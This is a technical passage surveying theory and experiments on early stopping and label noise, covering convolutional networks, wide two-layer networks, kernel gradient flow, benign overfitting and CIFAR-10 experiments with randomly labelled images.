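For the network with ordinary filters, two different quantities decide what happens. Whether the network first gives corrupted examples their true class depends on n·SNR². Whether the converged network predicts well on new noise patches depends on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), which equals (n·SNR²)² × d/n. When d is much larger than n, the second can be large even if the first is small. Take 100 examples, σ = 1, d = 1,000,000 and a low flip rate:

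| Squared length of the signal | n·SNR² | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) | Corrupted training examples early on | Converged network on new noise patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Wrong label from the start | Poor |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | Wrong label from the start | Good |
| 50,000 | 5 | 250,000 | True class first, wrong label later | Good |

The theorems do not specify their constants, so the numbers are only illustrative. The first two rows follow the result of Kou and colleagues. The last entry in the third row relies on the calculation above and on their small experiment, because no theorem here covers it.

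In the third row, early stopping recovers the true labels of the training examples, but predictions on new inputs have little room to improve unless those inputs repeat the training noise. In the first row, the converged network predicts poorly, and stopping earlier would not fix this. Kou and colleagues proved that the ratio of the signal coefficient to the sum of the noise coefficients stays the same throughout training, up to constant factors. Stopping earlier therefore makes both smaller without making the signal much stronger relative to the noise.

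## Wide two-layer networks on noisy regression data: overfitting starts late

In the convolutional model, the network learned the signal before the noise, but the two times were of the same order. In a fully connected network, the gap can grow without limit with its width. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated that a network with m hidden units learns in a time that does not depend on m and overfits only after a time of order m. This separation requires small initial output weights and a training set that grows in proportion to the network.

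### Additive noise instead of flipped labels

Each input x is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and its label is

y = φ(u·x) + ε.

Here u is a fixed unit vector, φ is a nonlinear function, and ε is normal noise with standard deviation τ. The label depends on the input only through u·x, so the network has to learn the single direction u in d-dimensional space.

Every label y is slightly wrong, so there is no noise rate and no majority of clean labels. The residual still splits into a clean part, φ(u·x) minus the output, and the corruption ε. Positive and negative errors cancel over many examples, much as clean labels outweigh flipped ones in classification. Here, memorising a training example means reproducing its label y instead of φ(u·x).

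Montanari and Urbani define training and test error as half the mean squared difference between output and label, and their test labels contain fresh noise. A network that has learned φ(u·x) exactly therefore has training and test errors of τ²/2. An interpolating network's test error exceeds τ²/2 by half its mean squared distance from φ(u·x).

The network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

The hidden weights wᵢ have length 1 and start in random directions, and the output weights aᵢ all start at the same value. Gradient descent with very small steps trains both layers on squared loss. The number of training examples is n = αmd, so α is roughly the number of examples per weight. In the main examples α is 0.3, which makes the network overparameterised.

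### What dynamical mean field theory computes

All the weights influence one another through the residual they share, so tracking each one is impractical. Dynamical mean field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses, replaces the individual weights with equations for a few averages. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the result as a random process for one "representative" neuron, with a noise term and a memory term. The memory term is there because training reuses the same examples, so earlier steps affect later ones through the residual.

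Because the output weights start equal, all neurons behave alike in these equations. The main unknowns are the output weight a(t) and the alignment v(t), the inner product of a neuron's weights with u. Other unknowns describe how a neuron's weights relate to its own earlier weights and to those of other neurons. Together, these unknowns give the training and test errors when n and d are very large. Montanari and Urbani then let m grow too.

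Montanari and Urbani's main approximation is to replace the error on each training example, which is a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. This doesn't change the test error of any given set of weights, but it may change the path that training takes. Equations without this replacement exist, but they are harder to analyse for large m. The analysis of large m is not rigorous either. They guess how each quantity scales with m, check that the guess satisfies the equations, and compare it with numerical solutions.

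### From learning to overfitting

For a network with small initial output weights, the calculation gives three regimes:

| Time | Alignment with u | Output weights | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1 | Rises from 0 | Order 1 | Falls | Almost equal to training error |
| Between 1 and m | Stays high | Grow, but stay far below √m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
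| Order m and later | Falls to order 1/√m | Grow to order √m | Falls to zero | Rises |

At times of order 1, a and v follow two equations:

dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)(φ̂′(v) − a h′(v²)v) 

da/dt = α(φ̂(v) − a h(v²)).

Here φ̂(v) is the average product of the target and the output of a neuron with alignment v, and h(q) is the average product of two neurons' outputs when their weights have inner product q. The noise level τ appears in neither equation, so the network trains as if its labels were correct.

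In one of their examples, φ equals the activation function σ, h(q) = φ̂(q) = 0.9q + q³/6, and τ = 0.6. In a numerical solution of the two equations starting from a = 1, the error falls from 0.71 to about 0.28 at t = 3.3 and 0.20 at t = 6.7. It approaches its lowest possible value, τ²/2 = 0.18, as a and v approach 1.

In a network of finite width, a and v drift from this solution by an amount of order t/m. The drift is negligible until t is comparable to m, so stopping at any time within a long period gives nearly the best test error, and this period gets longer as m grows.

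Once t reaches order m, the network starts to fit the noise. Its neurons turn away from u, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". In their numerical solutions, the product av stays close to 1, so the network keeps some dependence on u. A neuron almost perpendicular to u responds weakly and almost linearly to u·x, and the large output weights compensate for the weak response. The network therefore keeps the linear part of the target and loses the rest.

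It ends with the test error of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data:

½[τ² + ‖φ‖² − φ̂′(0)²/h′(0) + γ²(h(1) − h′(0))],

where ‖φ‖² is the mean square of the target and γ is the final value of a/√m. In the example, ‖φ‖² is 1.07 and the linear part accounts for 0.9 of it. Losing the remaining 0.17 alone raises the test error from 0.18 to 0.26. The term with γ² adds the cost of the irregular function that the network uses to fit the noise.

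### Why noise needs large output weights and a long time

Even with more weights than training examples, a wide network of this kind can interpolate only if its output weights are large. One neuron has d adjustable weights and faces n independent noise values, so its outputs can match the noise only with a correlation of order √(d/n). The network averages m neurons and multiplies them by a, which raises the limit to order a√(d/n). To reproduce the noise, this must be at least of order τ, so a must be at least of order

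τ√(n/d) = τ√(αm).

Montanari and Urbani take the bound from a 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett. A network 100 times as wide needs output weights about 10 times as large. In their analysis, the size of the output weights limits memorisation, whereas Li and colleagues had tied memorisation to how far the hidden weights move from their starting point.

The output weights also grow slowly. Each changes at a rate of α times the average product of the residual and its neuron's output. Once the network has learned the target, the residual is mostly noise, so this average is at most of order τ√(d/n), or about 1/√m. At that speed, a weight takes a time of order m to reach a size of order √m.

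For labels that are pure noise, Montanari and Urbani derive from their equations that a grows in proportion to t/√m at times between √m and m. When the labels contain a signal, a starts growing even more slowly, at a rate of order 1/m. In their numerical solutions for this case, a still reaches order √m at times of order m, but the solutions cover too few widths to determine the exact scaling after that.

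While the output weights grow, the rest of the network adjusts quickly. At any moment, the training error is close to what it would be if the output weights were frozen at their current size and the hidden weights were trained to convergence. The output weights stop growing at about the smallest size that lets gradient descent interpolate the training data.

### More width or more data?

The finding that wider networks overfit later depends on keeping α fixed, so a network twice as wide also gets twice as many training examples. In the argument above, the required output weights grow as √(n/d) and their speed falls as √(d/n), so overfitting takes roughly n/d times as long as learning. Widening a network without adding data leaves this ratio unchanged.

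An appendix by Montanari and Urbani supports this reading. They hold n/d fixed, set all the output weights to 1 and train only the hidden weights on pure noise. In their example, very wide networks interpolate if n/d is below about 1.18, even though the output weights cannot grow. Interpolation takes time proportional to m, but in the units used here every neuron moves m times more slowly when n/d is fixed. Learning a signal would slow down by the same factor, so a wider network would gain no extra time between learning and overfitting.

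Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, depend on the size of the training set in a similar way. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the training time before these models start to reproduce training examples grows linearly with the size of the training set, while the time they need to generate good samples stays constant.

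### Starting with large output weights

The delay also requires small initial output weights. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) repeats this condition and predicts the same two timescales in models whose internal state evolves over time.

If the output weights start at γ₀√m instead, training begins in the lazy regime. Within a time of order 1/m, the network learns the linear part of the target, while each neuron moves only by order 1/√m. At times of order 1, the hidden weights move substantially, but perpendicular to u. The training error falls because the network is fitting noise, and the test error does not change.

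After the linear phase, the dynamics depend on γ₀. Above a threshold, the network interpolates at times of order 1. In the limit of large m, its test error is the same at interpolation as at the end of the linear phase, so stopping between the two does not lower it. This error is well above the best possible, so the overfitting is not benign. Below the threshold, the output weights have to grow before the network can interpolate, which again takes a time of order m, and the test error rises as they grow. Stopping early avoids that rise, but the network never learns the nonlinear part of the target.

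### What is proved

Two of the results are theorems about the actual network and do not use the Gaussian approximation. Both assume small initial output weights and suitably smooth, bounded functions.

The first limits how fast the output weights can grow. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cn), none of them exceeds a₀ + a₁t at any time t, where a₀ bounds their initial size and a₁ does not depend on m. The test error then exceeds the training error by at most

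C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m.

This is small while t is much less than m^(1/4), so overfitting cannot begin that early. For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is only 10, while the approximate theory predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000.

According to the second theorem, the network follows the two equations for a and v up to time (c₀ log m)^(1/3). With high probability, the average deviation of the weights and the deviation of the test error are at most of order m^ε(1/√m + 1/√d), for any ε > 0. The period covered by this guarantee grows with m, but extremely slowly.

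Neither theorem shows that overfitting ever happens. The time of order m, the loss of the learned direction and the final test error all rest on the approximate equations and their numerical solutions.

### Comparison with simulated networks

Montanari and Urbani compared the equations with real two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random subset of the examples at each step. On pure noise with τ = 0.6, the output weights barely changed until a time that increased with m. The training error then fell rapidly to zero. When they plotted a/√m against t/m, the curves for different widths nearly coincided, as the theory predicts.

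Other simulations trained networks on labels with a signal, using d = 200, α = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, which gives 60 training examples per hidden unit. The output weights, training error and test error agreed well with the equations. These simulations are the best evidence that the Gaussian approximation is harmless here, but they use the same idealised inputs as the theory.

### Losing features without fitting noise

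A network can also lose a learned direction when it has no noise to memorise. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied a similar network trained on a fresh batch of examples at every step. In the limit of very wide networks, the alignment first rises quickly while the output weights hardly move. The output weights then change slowly, and under some conditions they grow without bound while the alignment decays to zero.

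The proof requires the activation function's lowest-order nonlinear part to be missing from the target or to enter it with the opposite sign, with some further conditions. It also requires large enough initial output weights. The alignment decays as a power of time, for example as t^(−1/4) or t^(−1/3) in simulations by Imai and colleagues. In real networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden units, they saw the alignment decline gradually over 10,000 steps while the output weights grew.

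These conditions do not hold in Montanari and Urbani's example where φ equals σ, so the loss of alignment there must come from reusing noisy examples. Early stopping also has different effects in the two cases. With fresh data, training directly reduces the test error, which keeps falling even as the alignment disappears. Stopping early would preserve the learned direction but would not lower the test error.

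## Kernel gradient flow: when stopping early helps and when it does not

In Montanari and Urbani's analysis, a network that starts with small output weights reaches its lowest test error long before it interpolates. A model with a fixed kernel may reach its lowest test error at interpolation, even when many labels are wrong. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derived the exact condition for this on one kind of data. The condition depends on how much regularisation the kernel itself provides, so this section begins with how early stopping relates to explicit regularisation.

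### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression is training to convergence with Hu and colleagues' distance penalty, measured from zero. With a penalty of strength λ, it fits a fraction s/(s + λ) of the labels along a direction with eigenvalue s. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, fits a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) by time t. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two at λ = 1/t, where the fractions are:

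| Eigenvalue s | Gradient flow at time t | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1/t | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1/t | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10/t | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Both methods fit the directions with eigenvalues well above 1/t and mostly ignore those well below it. Ali and colleagues credit a 2007 paper by Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto with pointing out that early stopping, like ridge, is a spectral filter. The match is only approximate, because ridge would need a different penalty in each direction to reproduce gradient flow exactly. That penalty is s/(exp(ts) − 1), which is close to 1/t in slow directions and almost zero in fast ones.

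The error in a single weight shows why stopping can help. Suppose the n labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and the true weight in a direction with eigenvalue s is β. At time t, the expected squared error of the learned weight is

β² exp(−2ts) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−ts))²/s.

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, and it falls with time. The second term comes from the noise and rises towards σ²/(ns), which is very large in slow directions.

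Ali and colleagues proved that this error, summed over all directions, is at most 1.69 times the error of ridge with λ = 1/t, at every t and for any inputs. If both methods use their best setting and the true weights have no preferred direction, gradient flow's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. The best ridge penalty is then proportional to the noise variance divided by the average squared weight.

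The best stopping time depends on the unknown function, but Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, found a rule that needs no held-out data. It uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and the noise level to estimate when further training will add more noise than signal. They proved that an upper bound on the error falls as 1/t until the chosen time, and that a lower bound on the expected error rises afterwards. For several standard kernels, no method can improve on the error at the chosen time by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In a simulation with 100 noisy points on a V-shaped curve, the error reached its minimum within about 20 steps and then rose. The rule requires a known noise level and a true function that is smooth enough for the kernel.

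### What interpolation costs

How bad the converged model is depends on the small eigenvalues. Gradient flow that starts from zero converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest weights. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when this solution predicts almost as well as the best linear model, despite noise in the labels. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe what remains after the first k directions:

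r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with all sums over i > k.

If the remaining variances are equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Now let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k is a small fraction of n, fitting the noise adds an error of order

σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

If k is larger, the added error is at least a constant multiple of σ². The first k directions behave as in ordinary regression with k weights. The remaining directions absorb the rest of the noise, and the more of them there are, the less this noise affects new predictions. To keep the signal, the sum of the variances must also be small compared with nλ₁.

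For example, with 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001, k is 10 and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01. Interpolation therefore adds about 2% of the noise variance to the test error, up to a constant. In the matrix of inner products between training examples, the small directions add about 10 to each diagonal entry and only about 0.03 to the others. Ridge regression also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the small directions act as a ridge penalty of about 10 on the ten large directions, while also letting the model fit every label.

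Benign overfitting requires many small covariance eigenvalues of similar size. If the eigenvalues stay fixed as the number of examples n grows, overfitting is never benign when the i-th eigenvalue falls as a power of i, but it is benign when the i-th eigenvalue falls as 1/(i log²(i + 1)). Bartlett and colleagues found many more benign cases when the number of dimensions grows faster than n.

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by how their test error behaves as the training set grows without limit. Besides benign overfitting, they distinguish tempered overfitting, where the error settles at a finite value worse than in the benign case, and catastrophic overfitting, where the error diverges or, in classification, is no better than guessing.

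For kernel regression with a fixed spectrum, *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) relates these types of overfitting to the limit of k/r_k as k grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−p) with p > 1, the limit is p − 1, so the overfitting is tempered. Mallinar and colleagues found that the excess error then approaches p − 1 times the noise variance. Laplace kernels and the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks have eigenvalues of this form, and their excess error shrinks roughly as 1/d for d-dimensional inputs. The eigenvalues of Gaussian kernels fall much faster, and these kernels overfit catastrophically.

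Mallinar and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on a two-class version of MNIST. It looked benign after one epoch and tempered after training to interpolation. Their large ResNet, which interpolated a two-class version of CIFAR-10, had higher test error when more labels were flipped, and larger training sets did not remove the effect.

### A linear rule and random labels

These types describe only the endpoint. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared the endpoint with every earlier time in the same run. They used a model that Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) designed in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* to study learners that must learn a rule and also memorise exceptions to it.

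Each of the n inputs x is a random point on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Its label is the sign of w·x, where w is a fixed random vector, except that with probability ε the label is a coin flip instead. Half of the coin flips agree with that sign, so the noise rate is ε/2. Test error is measured against the sign of w·x, without the coin flips. Both n and d are very large, and n/d is fixed.

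The model has a fixed kernel σ(x·x′/d), where σ is smooth near zero. For two different inputs x·x′/d is close to 0, and for an input and itself it is exactly 1. Only the behaviour of σ at these two points matters, and the kernel matrix is approximately

μ₁²C + μ_*²I,

where C has entries x·x′/d, μ₁² = σ′(0) and μ_*² = σ(1) − σ(0) − σ′(0). (There is also a constant term, which does not affect the errors in this limit.)

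The first part is a linear kernel, which lets each training example affect predictions on other inputs. The second part comes from the kernel's higher-order terms and connects each example only with itself. It lets the model fit any training label, but it does not connect a new input to any training example.

### The kernel's built-in ridge

Let b = (μ_*/μ₁)² and let s be an eigenvalue of C. With time rescaled to absorb μ₁², a model that starts from zero has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−t(s + b)) of the training labels in that direction by time t. Its predictions on new inputs use only the linear part, which reduces the fraction to

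F(s) = s/(s + b) × (1 − exp(−t(s + b))).

At convergence, F(s) is s/(s + b). The model then fits every training label exactly, yet on new inputs it predicts like linear ridge regression with penalty b.

Farné and colleagues calculated the best penalty for this problem. The quantity w·x/√d has variance 1, and its correlation with the label is a = (1 − ε)√(2/π). A label is therefore a linear signal of variance a² plus a remainder of variance 1 − a², which a linear model can only treat as noise. As in the analysis of Ali and colleagues, the best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal:

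b_c = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

Even without random labels, b_c is 0.57, because no linear function takes only the values +1 and −1. An explicit ridge penalty can make up the difference if b is less than b_c, but if b is greater, the kernel already regularises too strongly and the best extra penalty is zero.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that b_c also decides whether to stop early. They describe a kernel by the angle γ for which tan γ = μ₁/μ_*, so a large angle means a weak higher-order part and a small b. The critical angle satisfies

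tan γ_c = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

If γ is greater than the critical angle γ_c, the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises; otherwise, it falls until interpolation. For ε = 0.1, b_c is 0.939 and tan γ_c is 1.032, so γ_c is 0.801 radians, or 0.255π. More random labels make γ_c smaller, so early stopping is unnecessary only for kernels with a stronger higher-order part.

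The next table applies these formulas to four kernels. The first two describe very wide networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The third is the tangent kernel H from the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, for a network in which the hidden weights are trained instead. The errors are for ε = 0.1 and n/d = 2.2.

| Kernel | b | Convergence is best up to this fraction of random labels | Test error at convergence |
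| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output weights only, error-function units | 0.09 | Never | 22.1% |
| Output weights only, ReLU units | 0.36 | Never | 21.2% |
| Tangent kernel of Du and colleagues | 1 | 11% | 20.8% |
| Any kernel with γ = π/5 | 1.89 | 26% | 21.1% |

With the first two kernels, early stopping helps even if every label is correct. With the tangent kernel, it does not help at ε = 0.1, where 5% of the labels are wrong. The lowest error that any kernel of this kind can reach at any time is also about 20.8%. Stopping early could therefore lower the error by at most 1.3 percentage points with the first kernel and 0.4 with the second.

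### Why the slowest directions decide

Suppose that half of the d directions had eigenvalue 0.5 and the other half had eigenvalue 3. The test error depends only on the angle between the learned linear function and w, so only the ratio F(0.5)/F(3) matters. For the lowest error, F(s) should be proportional to s/(s + b_c), and at ε = 0.1 that makes the ideal ratio 0.46. Training starts from zero with a ratio of 0.17 for every kernel, and the ratio rises as the slow directions catch up:

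| b | Ratio at convergence | Test error at convergence | Lowest test error during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 24.9% | 23.3%, at t = 1.2 |
| 0.94 | 0.46 | 23.3% | 23.3%, at convergence |
| 3 | 0.29 | 23.9% | 23.9%, at convergence |

The ratio goes past 0.46 when b = 0.1, so training should stop when it reaches that value. When b = 3, the ratio never reaches 0.46, so more training always helps.

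The eigenvalues of C cover a continuous range, and the proof compares how much noise each direction contributes per unit of signal. At convergence, this ratio is proportional to (s + b_c)/(s + b).

- **If b is less than b_c,** the slowest directions contribute the most noise per unit of signal. They are also the last to converge, so late in training the model adds noise at a worse rate than its average so far, and the test error rises. Because the error always falls at the beginning, its minimum must lie at some finite time.
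- **If b is at least b_c,** the slowest directions contribute no more noise per unit of signal than the others. At any finite time they are also the furthest from convergence. Further training in them adds signal at a better rate than the average so far, and the test error keeps falling.

The sample ratio n/d changes how the eigenvalues are distributed, but not which directions are noisier, so the boundary is the same for every n/d. The starting weights do not change it either, since their effect fades during training. The boundary also holds for inputs with unequal variances, as long as w points in a random direction relative to them.

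### How much stopping gains

For the kernel with γ = π/5, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated how much lower the test error is at its minimum than at convergence, over a range of n/d and ε. The benefit of stopping early is exactly zero up to ε = 0.263. Above that, they mark contours where the benefit is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points. The ratio n/d affects the size of the benefit but not whether there is one.

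They also compared different kernels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, test error is lowest when F is proportional to s/(s + b_c). The critical kernel, which has b = b_c, has this F at convergence. At any finite time, the factor 1 − exp(−t(s + b)) gives every kernel's F a slightly different shape, so the critical kernel at interpolation has a lower test error than every early-stopped kernel in the family.

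The margin can be tiny, as at ε = 0.1 and n/d = 1.5 with training from zero, where the best early-stopped error is almost the same for all angles above γ_c. A good stopping time can nearly make up for a kernel with too little built-in ridge. An explicit ridge penalty makes up for it completely, but the model then no longer fits the training labels exactly. If a kernel has too much built-in ridge, neither method helps.

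One can also adjust the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−η(1 − x·x′/d)), b equals (exp(η) − 1 − η)/η, so a narrower kernel has a larger b. At ε = 0.1, the critical value of η is about 1.2. Choosing this value in advance would require knowing the fraction of random labels.

### Mislabelled examples and new inputs

The boundary concerns new inputs. Whether the model at first assigns a mislabelled training example to its true class depends on n/d, through a comparison similar to the one for the linear classifier. At the first step from zero, the example's own label pushes its output towards the wrong class with strength 1 + b. The other examples push it towards the true class with an average strength of (n/d) × a × |w·x|/√d, and the actual strength varies around this by about √(n/d).

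With ε = 0.1 and b = 1, the push towards the true class is stronger on only about a third of the mislabelled examples when n/d is 2.2, but on about 84% of them when n/d is 20. By convergence the model has memorised every mislabelled example. In the n/d = 20 run, the test error falls from 9.6% after the first step to 7.0% at convergence. So even when a model first recovers most of the true labels and later memorises all the wrong ones, stopping early can make it worse on new inputs.

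Stopping when test error is lowest does not always prevent memorisation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked their formulas in simulations with Gaussian kernels in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, and the measured errors followed the predicted curves. In two of the runs, the test error reached its minimum at a finite time, but only after the model had fitted at least 99% of the random labels.

### A signal that is visible only for a time

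When a model has no built-in ridge, noise in the slow directions can hide a signal the model has already learned. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyses a linear model that learns a square matrix A from noisy data. The true matrix is θvvᵀ, a signal of strength θ in a single direction v. In the paper's main example, half of the input directions have singular value 1 and half have 0.1. Learning speed is the square of the singular value, so the model learns 100 times more slowly in the second half. At convergence, the noise in the weights for that half is ten times larger.

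They followed the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ during training. Noise spreads most of these over a continuous band. A strong enough signal adds one eigenvalue outside the band, and its eigenvector is correlated with v. What happens to this eigenvalue depends on θ:

- A weak signal never produces an eigenvalue outside the band.
- A strong signal produces one that stays outside.
- A signal of intermediate strength, such as θ = 6, produces one while the fast directions are learning, and the band absorbs it again once the slow directions have fitted enough noise.

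In the third case, the correlation with v peaks inside the window. If all the singular values are equal, an eigenvalue that has left the band never returns. This agrees with the theory of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, in which early stopping would not help if there were only one speed of learning.

The three-way division is a conjecture that numerical solutions support. In simulations, Coeurdoux and colleagues saw the same temporary signal when the eigenvalues followed a power law, and also in both layers of a small nonlinear network. They measured whether v can be detected in the weights, but did not derive the test error.

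### Where the theory applies

The exact boundary holds for squared loss. Farné and colleagues also studied the hinge loss, which is zero once an output is on the correct side by a margin of 1. With this loss, no kernel reaches the lowest achievable test error while fitting all the random labels. At ε = 0.1 and n/d = 2.2, the ReLU kernel with the best ridge penalty had a test error of 20.3% under hinge loss and 20.8% under squared loss.

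The critical kernel is the best only within its family. In the same setting, the lowest error any method could reach is 20.1%, and the relative gap between the critical kernel and the best possible method grows with more data. With squared loss, the error of every kernel in the family eventually falls as 1/√(n/d), with the same constant for any kernel or ridge penalty, while the error of the best possible method falls as 1/(n/d).

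The rule also has to be linear, because when n is proportional to d, these kernels make essentially linear predictions on new inputs and could not learn a more complicated rule however long training ran. The boundary could move if w pointed along particular high-variance directions of the inputs, as the useful patterns in real data may.

Finally, the kernel is fixed, so b is fixed too. A network that learns features may have a better or worse balance between the shared and private parts. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, large convolutional networks gained almost nothing from early stopping, but the theory does not explain how training would give them a favourable kernel.

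## Image networks on CIFAR-10: whether stopping helps, and how to choose the moment

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied kernels because of a result they had seen in neural networks. On a cat-and-dog task with some randomly labelled images, their larger, deeper networks predicted best only after fitting every random label. Other networks on CIFAR-10 get clearly worse as they memorise, so the benefit of stopping depends on the data and the network. Where stopping does help, practitioners still have to choose when to stop without seeing the true labels.

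### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

The main training set contained 7,000 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with their true labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". The random labels stayed fixed throughout training. Since an automobile is neither, none of these labels is right by chance. Test error is the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks, ResNet-16 and WRN-28, which have extra connections that bypass some layers. They also included a model whose filters stay at their random starting values, so only the output weights are trained. Each model came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. They trained the networks on squared loss for 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate, without data augmentation or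 weight decay, and averaged each curve over about 30 random seeds. For the fixed-filter model, they could calculate the outcome of up to 10¹² steps of gradient descent.

With fixed filters, and in the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the model fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting all 1,400 random labels, and it barely rose afterwards. Parameter count alone cannot explain the difference, because the shallow and deep networks had similar numbers of parameters.

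These networks gave every automobile its assigned label, but their squared loss was still positive after 1,500 epochs and, apart from some spikes, still falling slowly, so they had not strictly reached interpolation. The experiment therefore shows that memorising the random labels did little damage within that time, but it does not show that training to convergence is best. All the seeds used the same 7,000 images, so the experiment also does not show how much the result varies between training sets.

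With fixed Gaussian kernels and 3,072 similar images, test error rose late in training for some kernel widths but rose little or not at all for others. The kernels without a late rise were not always the most accurate, so a flat test-error curve does not by itself indicate a good model.

### Changing the training recipe

Squared loss without augmentation is an unusual way to train an image classifier, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with a more common setup. They used logistic loss, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that rose for five epochs, fell until epoch 400 and then stayed small. They trained five architectures, each with about 2.7 million parameters, on 6,144 images. All five fitted every random label. Their test error then stayed close to its lowest value while the training loss kept falling, until the runs ended after 1,000 epochs for WRN-28 and 2,000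 for the others.

They then returned to squared loss and halved the learning rate, raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024, removed momentum, and switched to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The gap between the final and lowest test error varied but remained smaller in the large, deep networks. With ResNet-16, they also varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of automobiles from zero to 80%. These changes affected the network's accuracy, but none caused test error to rise substantially late in training.

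A more serious concern is that automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network may give them arbitrary labels without disturbing the boundary between the other two classes. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore replaced the automobiles with 1,400 more cats and dogs and labelled these at random. Half of such labels are right by chance, so only about 10% of all the training labels were wrong.

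With squared loss, the deeper networks at the two larger sizes again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Some then got visibly worse, but less than the two-layer network and the fixed-filter model did. With logistic loss and augmentation, every architecture stayed close to its lowest test error.

### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that in large networks trained on noisy labels, test error can fall, rise as the network starts to fit the noise, and then fall again. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent. In networks only just large enough to fit their training data, test error tended not to fall a second time, so early stopping helped those networks most. Nakkiran and colleagues suggested that training longer has a similar effect to enlarging the model.

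Heckel and Yilmaz proposed instead, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2021), that different parts of a network learn at different speeds and that each part has its own best stopping time. The test error combines the parts' contributions, so it can have more than one minimum during training.

The error formula for gradient flow in the previous section shows how this works in a linear model with two groups of weights, where the second group learns 100 times more slowly than the first. Each group starts with an error of 1 because it has learned none of its signal. At convergence, the only remaining error comes from noise, and it is 1 in the fast group and 0.25 in the slow one.

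| Time | Error from the fast group | Error from the slow group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
| 161 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Convergence | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The total first rises because the fast group is fitting noise while the slow group has hardly started to learn. Stopping at the first minimum, where the total is 1.49, is worse than training to convergence. No single stopping time is best for both groups. If we make the slow group learn 232 times faster, both groups reach their minimum at time 0.7, where the total is 0.70.

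Heckel and Yilmaz applied the same idea to convolutional networks. Adjusting the learning rates of individual layers removed the double descent and made the early-stopped networks more accurate. In such cases, a second fall in test error is a sign that better learning rates would make early stopping more useful.

Double descent may explain some disagreements between experiments. If a run ends while the test error is rising, early stopping looks more useful than it would in a longer run, where the error falls again. Double descent cannot explain all the disagreements, because in some networks the test error rises and then stays high.

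### Why other networks still get worse

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025, *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, which spreads the wrong labels evenly over the classes. Test error fell, rose as the network fitted the wrong labels, and then levelled off above its minimum. Early stopping therefore helped even though the network is deep and heavily overparameterised, with about 11 million weights, or 280 for each of its 40,000 training images.

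| Experiment | Classes | Wrong labels | Parameters per image | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, deep networks, random labels on automobiles | 2 | None on cats or dogs | 100 to 440 | Little or no rise in test error |
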